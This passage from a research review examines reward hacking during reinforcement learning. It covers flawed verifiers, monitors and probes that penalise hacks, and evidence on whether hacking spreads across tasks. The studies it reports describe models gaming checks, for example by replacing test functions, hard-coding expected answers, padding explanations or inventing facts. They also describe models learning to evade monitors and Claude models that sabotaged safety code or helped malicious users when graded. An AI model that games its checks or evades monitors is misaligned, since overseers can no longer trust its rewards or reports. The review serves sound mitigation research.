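Training against the recall and sufficiency verifiers led the model to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The decision-only verifier failed because every answer soon earned the full reward, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Frequent random verifier errors also did a lot of harm, partly because an explanation can cite any of ten features. With an error rate of 15% per feature, the verifier makes at least one error on about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

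The outdated policy and the coarse categories did little or no harm because they mostly ranked explanations in the right order, even when the scores were wrong. The language-model judge also did well, but it only had to identify the features an explanation cited, which is much easier than judging medical advice.

Before training, a developer can measure how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula that relates this ranking error to the damage:

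damage ≈ β × s × u

The formula for predicted damage is β × s × u. Damage is the true score lost compared with training on the exact verifier, s is the ranking error, and u is the share of training steps in which answers to the same question earned different rewards. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored them too low. If s is 0.2 and u is 0.6, the formula predicts a loss of 0.22 for a verifier that scores too high and 0.09 for one that scores too low.

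When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, the constants were only 0.565 and 0.175, and the same example gives losses of 0.07 and 0.02. Generous verifiers again did more harm for the same ranking error, but the formula can't predict how much. All ten repeat runs with the sufficiency verifier ended below the exact control, by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. They tested several explanations for the difference, including the trained adapter's size and the numerical precision, and none accounted for it.

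The model's starting ability mattered in one comparison. A Phi-3.5-mini model that started at 0.672 lost 0.017 with the sufficiency verifier, while a better-prepared version that started at 0.764 lost 0.087. This is weak evidence that hardening becomes more valuable as models improve.

These experiments weaken a good verifier instead of repairing a bad one, but they compare the result with the exact control, as a test of hardening would. In the original runs, switching from the sufficiency verifier to the exact one would have raised the final score by about 0.22. This probably differs from Zhang's 0.20 percentage points because the verifiers make different types of error. Padding an explanation works on every access-control question, whereas each weak MBPP suite accepts different bugs.

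### Adding a monitor in coding, medicine and biography

A developer who can't repair a flawed check can add a second verifier, called a monitor, which looks for hacking and changes the reward when it finds some. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B in three environments with known flaws:

- In coding, the model could replace the function that ran its tests.
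- In medical conversations, each patient suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. Agreeing with the physician's reference answer earned 1 point, but agreeing with a mistaken patient still earned 0.5.
- In biographies of famous people, the reward counted facts as well as checking their accuracy, so the model could raise its score by inventing more.

An earlier study by the same team, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, covered coding and medicine. With its best methods, models performed as well as those trained without the flaw, and hacking did not increase significantly, although results varied between runs.

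In *Steering RL Training* (2025), a model trained on coding problems with a flawed verifier and no monitor hacked 79% of the time. When a perfect monitor penalised every hack, hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the flaw. Discarding the hacked answers instead of penalising them left a hacking rate of 0.9%. The study also tested inoculation prompting, which tells the model to hack during training and removes the instruction afterwards. This method does not fix the verifier, and its results varied widely between runs. Each method had only three runs.

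Realistic monitors did much worse in the later coding experiments. With a basic penalty, most runs still ended in hacking, because a policy can learn to evade a monitor that was accurate before training. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as the realistic ones or better, even when they were no more accurate.

The rewards explain how accurate a monitor with random errors has to be. A program that passed earned 3.5 points, honestly or not, and one that ran but failed earned 0.5. The monitor subtracted 3 points from anything it flagged. Suppose that 35% of honest attempts succeed and the monitor is right 90% of the time:

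- Hacking earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average.
- An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

When the monitor is 70% accurate, the average reward is 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for an honest attempt. The two are equal at 82.5% accuracy. If 60% of honest attempts succeed, the monitor needs to be only 70% accurate for the averages to be equal.

This calculation also suggests that easier problems should reduce hacking, which is what Wong and colleagues found. Without a monitor, all runs on their hardest set of coding problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest set.

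The team then applied what had worked in coding to medicine and biography. They made the monitors flag more answers, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. For probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, they discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. The table shows the percentage-point change in hacking compared with training without a monitor.

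| Environment | Basic probe | Improved probe | Basic judge | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversation | No reduction | −22.4 | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biography | No reduction | −9 | No reduction | −86.2 |

In medicine, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the flaw. That level is above zero because even the untrained model sometimes agreed with mistaken patients. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not lower it.

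The improved judge worked just as well on biographies, but the probe did not. The probe had caught 68% of the invented facts in its training data, but it caught only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during the policy's training. All of the individual changes helped in medicine, but on biographies, using the easier problems and discarding flagged answers made the probe slightly worse.

The method therefore transferred to both new domains, but a developer would have to retest its settings in each. Wong and colleagues also knew the flaw in each environment, which a developer often does not. They described reward hacking only in general terms in the judge's instructions, but they set the judge's threshold using examples from the same environment.

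### Whether learned hacking spreads

If hacking spreads from one task to others, a single weak verifier can make a model worse on tasks whose own verifiers are sound. Hardening that verifier would then help more than results on its own task suggest.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model submits its answer as code and can also rewrite the tests or the problem. In this experiment, described earlier, 1.2% of the training examples contained hacking. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution.

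The trained models also hacked the programming exercises in HumanEval. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share containing a hack rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after training on the examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. The models mostly interfered with the tests in the arithmetic game, but on HumanEval they wrote programs that hard-coded the expected answers to the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to identify the hacks, and its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

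Khalifa and colleagues penalised hacks in the arithmetic game and then tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on other tasks. With larger penalties, the model's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. This is direct evidence that hardening the reward on one task can reduce a model's hacking on others.

The repair was incomplete, since 15% is still five times the rate before any training. Even with the largest penalty, a hack scored 0.25 points while an honest failure scored zero. The model had already learned from examples that contained hacking, too.

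Removing those examples worked better in the game itself. Hacking stayed near zero, and by the end the model really solved about 78% of problems, more than with any other method. The verifier was as easy to exploit as before, so cleaner training data can sometimes make up for a weak verifier.

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, examined whether hacking spreads from one type of exploit to another. The group fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types in coding and tested them on 13 others. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both learned to find new exploits, each finding about 35% of them when asked to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI did not compare these results with training on a repaired verifier.

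Smaller Qwen 3 models were also slow to learn hacking through reinforcement learning on EleutherAI's tasks, which used 26 exploit types of varying difficulty. But Qwen3-4B hacked within about 100 steps in Wong and colleagues' coding environment, where every task had the same simple flaw.

The padding in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment also spread, though only to similar tasks. When they tested the model trained with the sufficiency verifier on real access policies it had never seen, it still cited nearly every feature. It also had the highest overall score, because the scoring formula happened to favour long lists on those policies. An average score on new tasks can therefore miss padding that a count of cited features would reveal.

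Evidence is mixed on whether hacking spreads beyond the kind of task on which the model learned it. In work from August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The model hacked many benchmarks. On safety tests that did not mention grading, it did no worse than the ordinary Claude Opus and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with such things when the prompt said it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. The blog gives no rates for this behaviour.

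Khalifa and colleagues describe an earlier Anthropic study in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding benchmarks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings. *Steering RL Training* adds that Anthropic could reduce the spread of this behaviour in a large model by penalising hacks, using a monitor that made no mistakes.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that hacking may stay contained if the model treats it as acceptable within graded tasks, rather than as a sign of what kind of agent it is. It cites an experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in general. This wider effect did not appear when the user asked for the code as part of a cybersecurity class. The support is indirect because the experiment did not involve hacking a grader. The blog also reports a suggestion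 by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that models learn to exploit automatic graders but to flatter graders that resemble people. If he is right, better tests for code would do little to prevent flattery in ordinary conversation.

### Updating the verifier as the policy improves

A verifier that is adequate at the start of training may not remain so. Zhang cites an argument that no fixed reward stays adequate as a model becomes more capable. His own results show no such failure on short programs, where the share of false positives stayed flat. The risk is probably greater for large systems. In *SpecBench*, the gap between scores on visible and held-out tests tended to widen with system size, although the study compared different tasks and trained no models.

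For short programs, sampling from the model before training can show where the tests need repair. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This predicted well which tasks would produce false positives during training (rank correlation 0.80). On tasks that this audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

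Programs from the training run then revealed weak tests for 74 more tasks, which the first audit had missed because it used too few samples. A developer could repeat the audit during training and repair only the worst suites, since 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of all false positives. Finding those suites still requires a stronger set of tests for comparison.

Developers can also train monitors on earlier runs. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on answers from three coding runs that had ended in hacking. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, none ended in hacking. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds. But a developer first has to let several runs end in hacking and label the results, which Wong and colleagues consider too expensive for most large training runs.

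Neither study changed the verifier partway through a run. Doing so would make the training reward harder to interpret, because a drop could mean that the policy had got worse or that the new verifier didn't reward an exploit that the old one had. To tell the two apart, a developer would need to score the policy on the same held-out test before and after the change.
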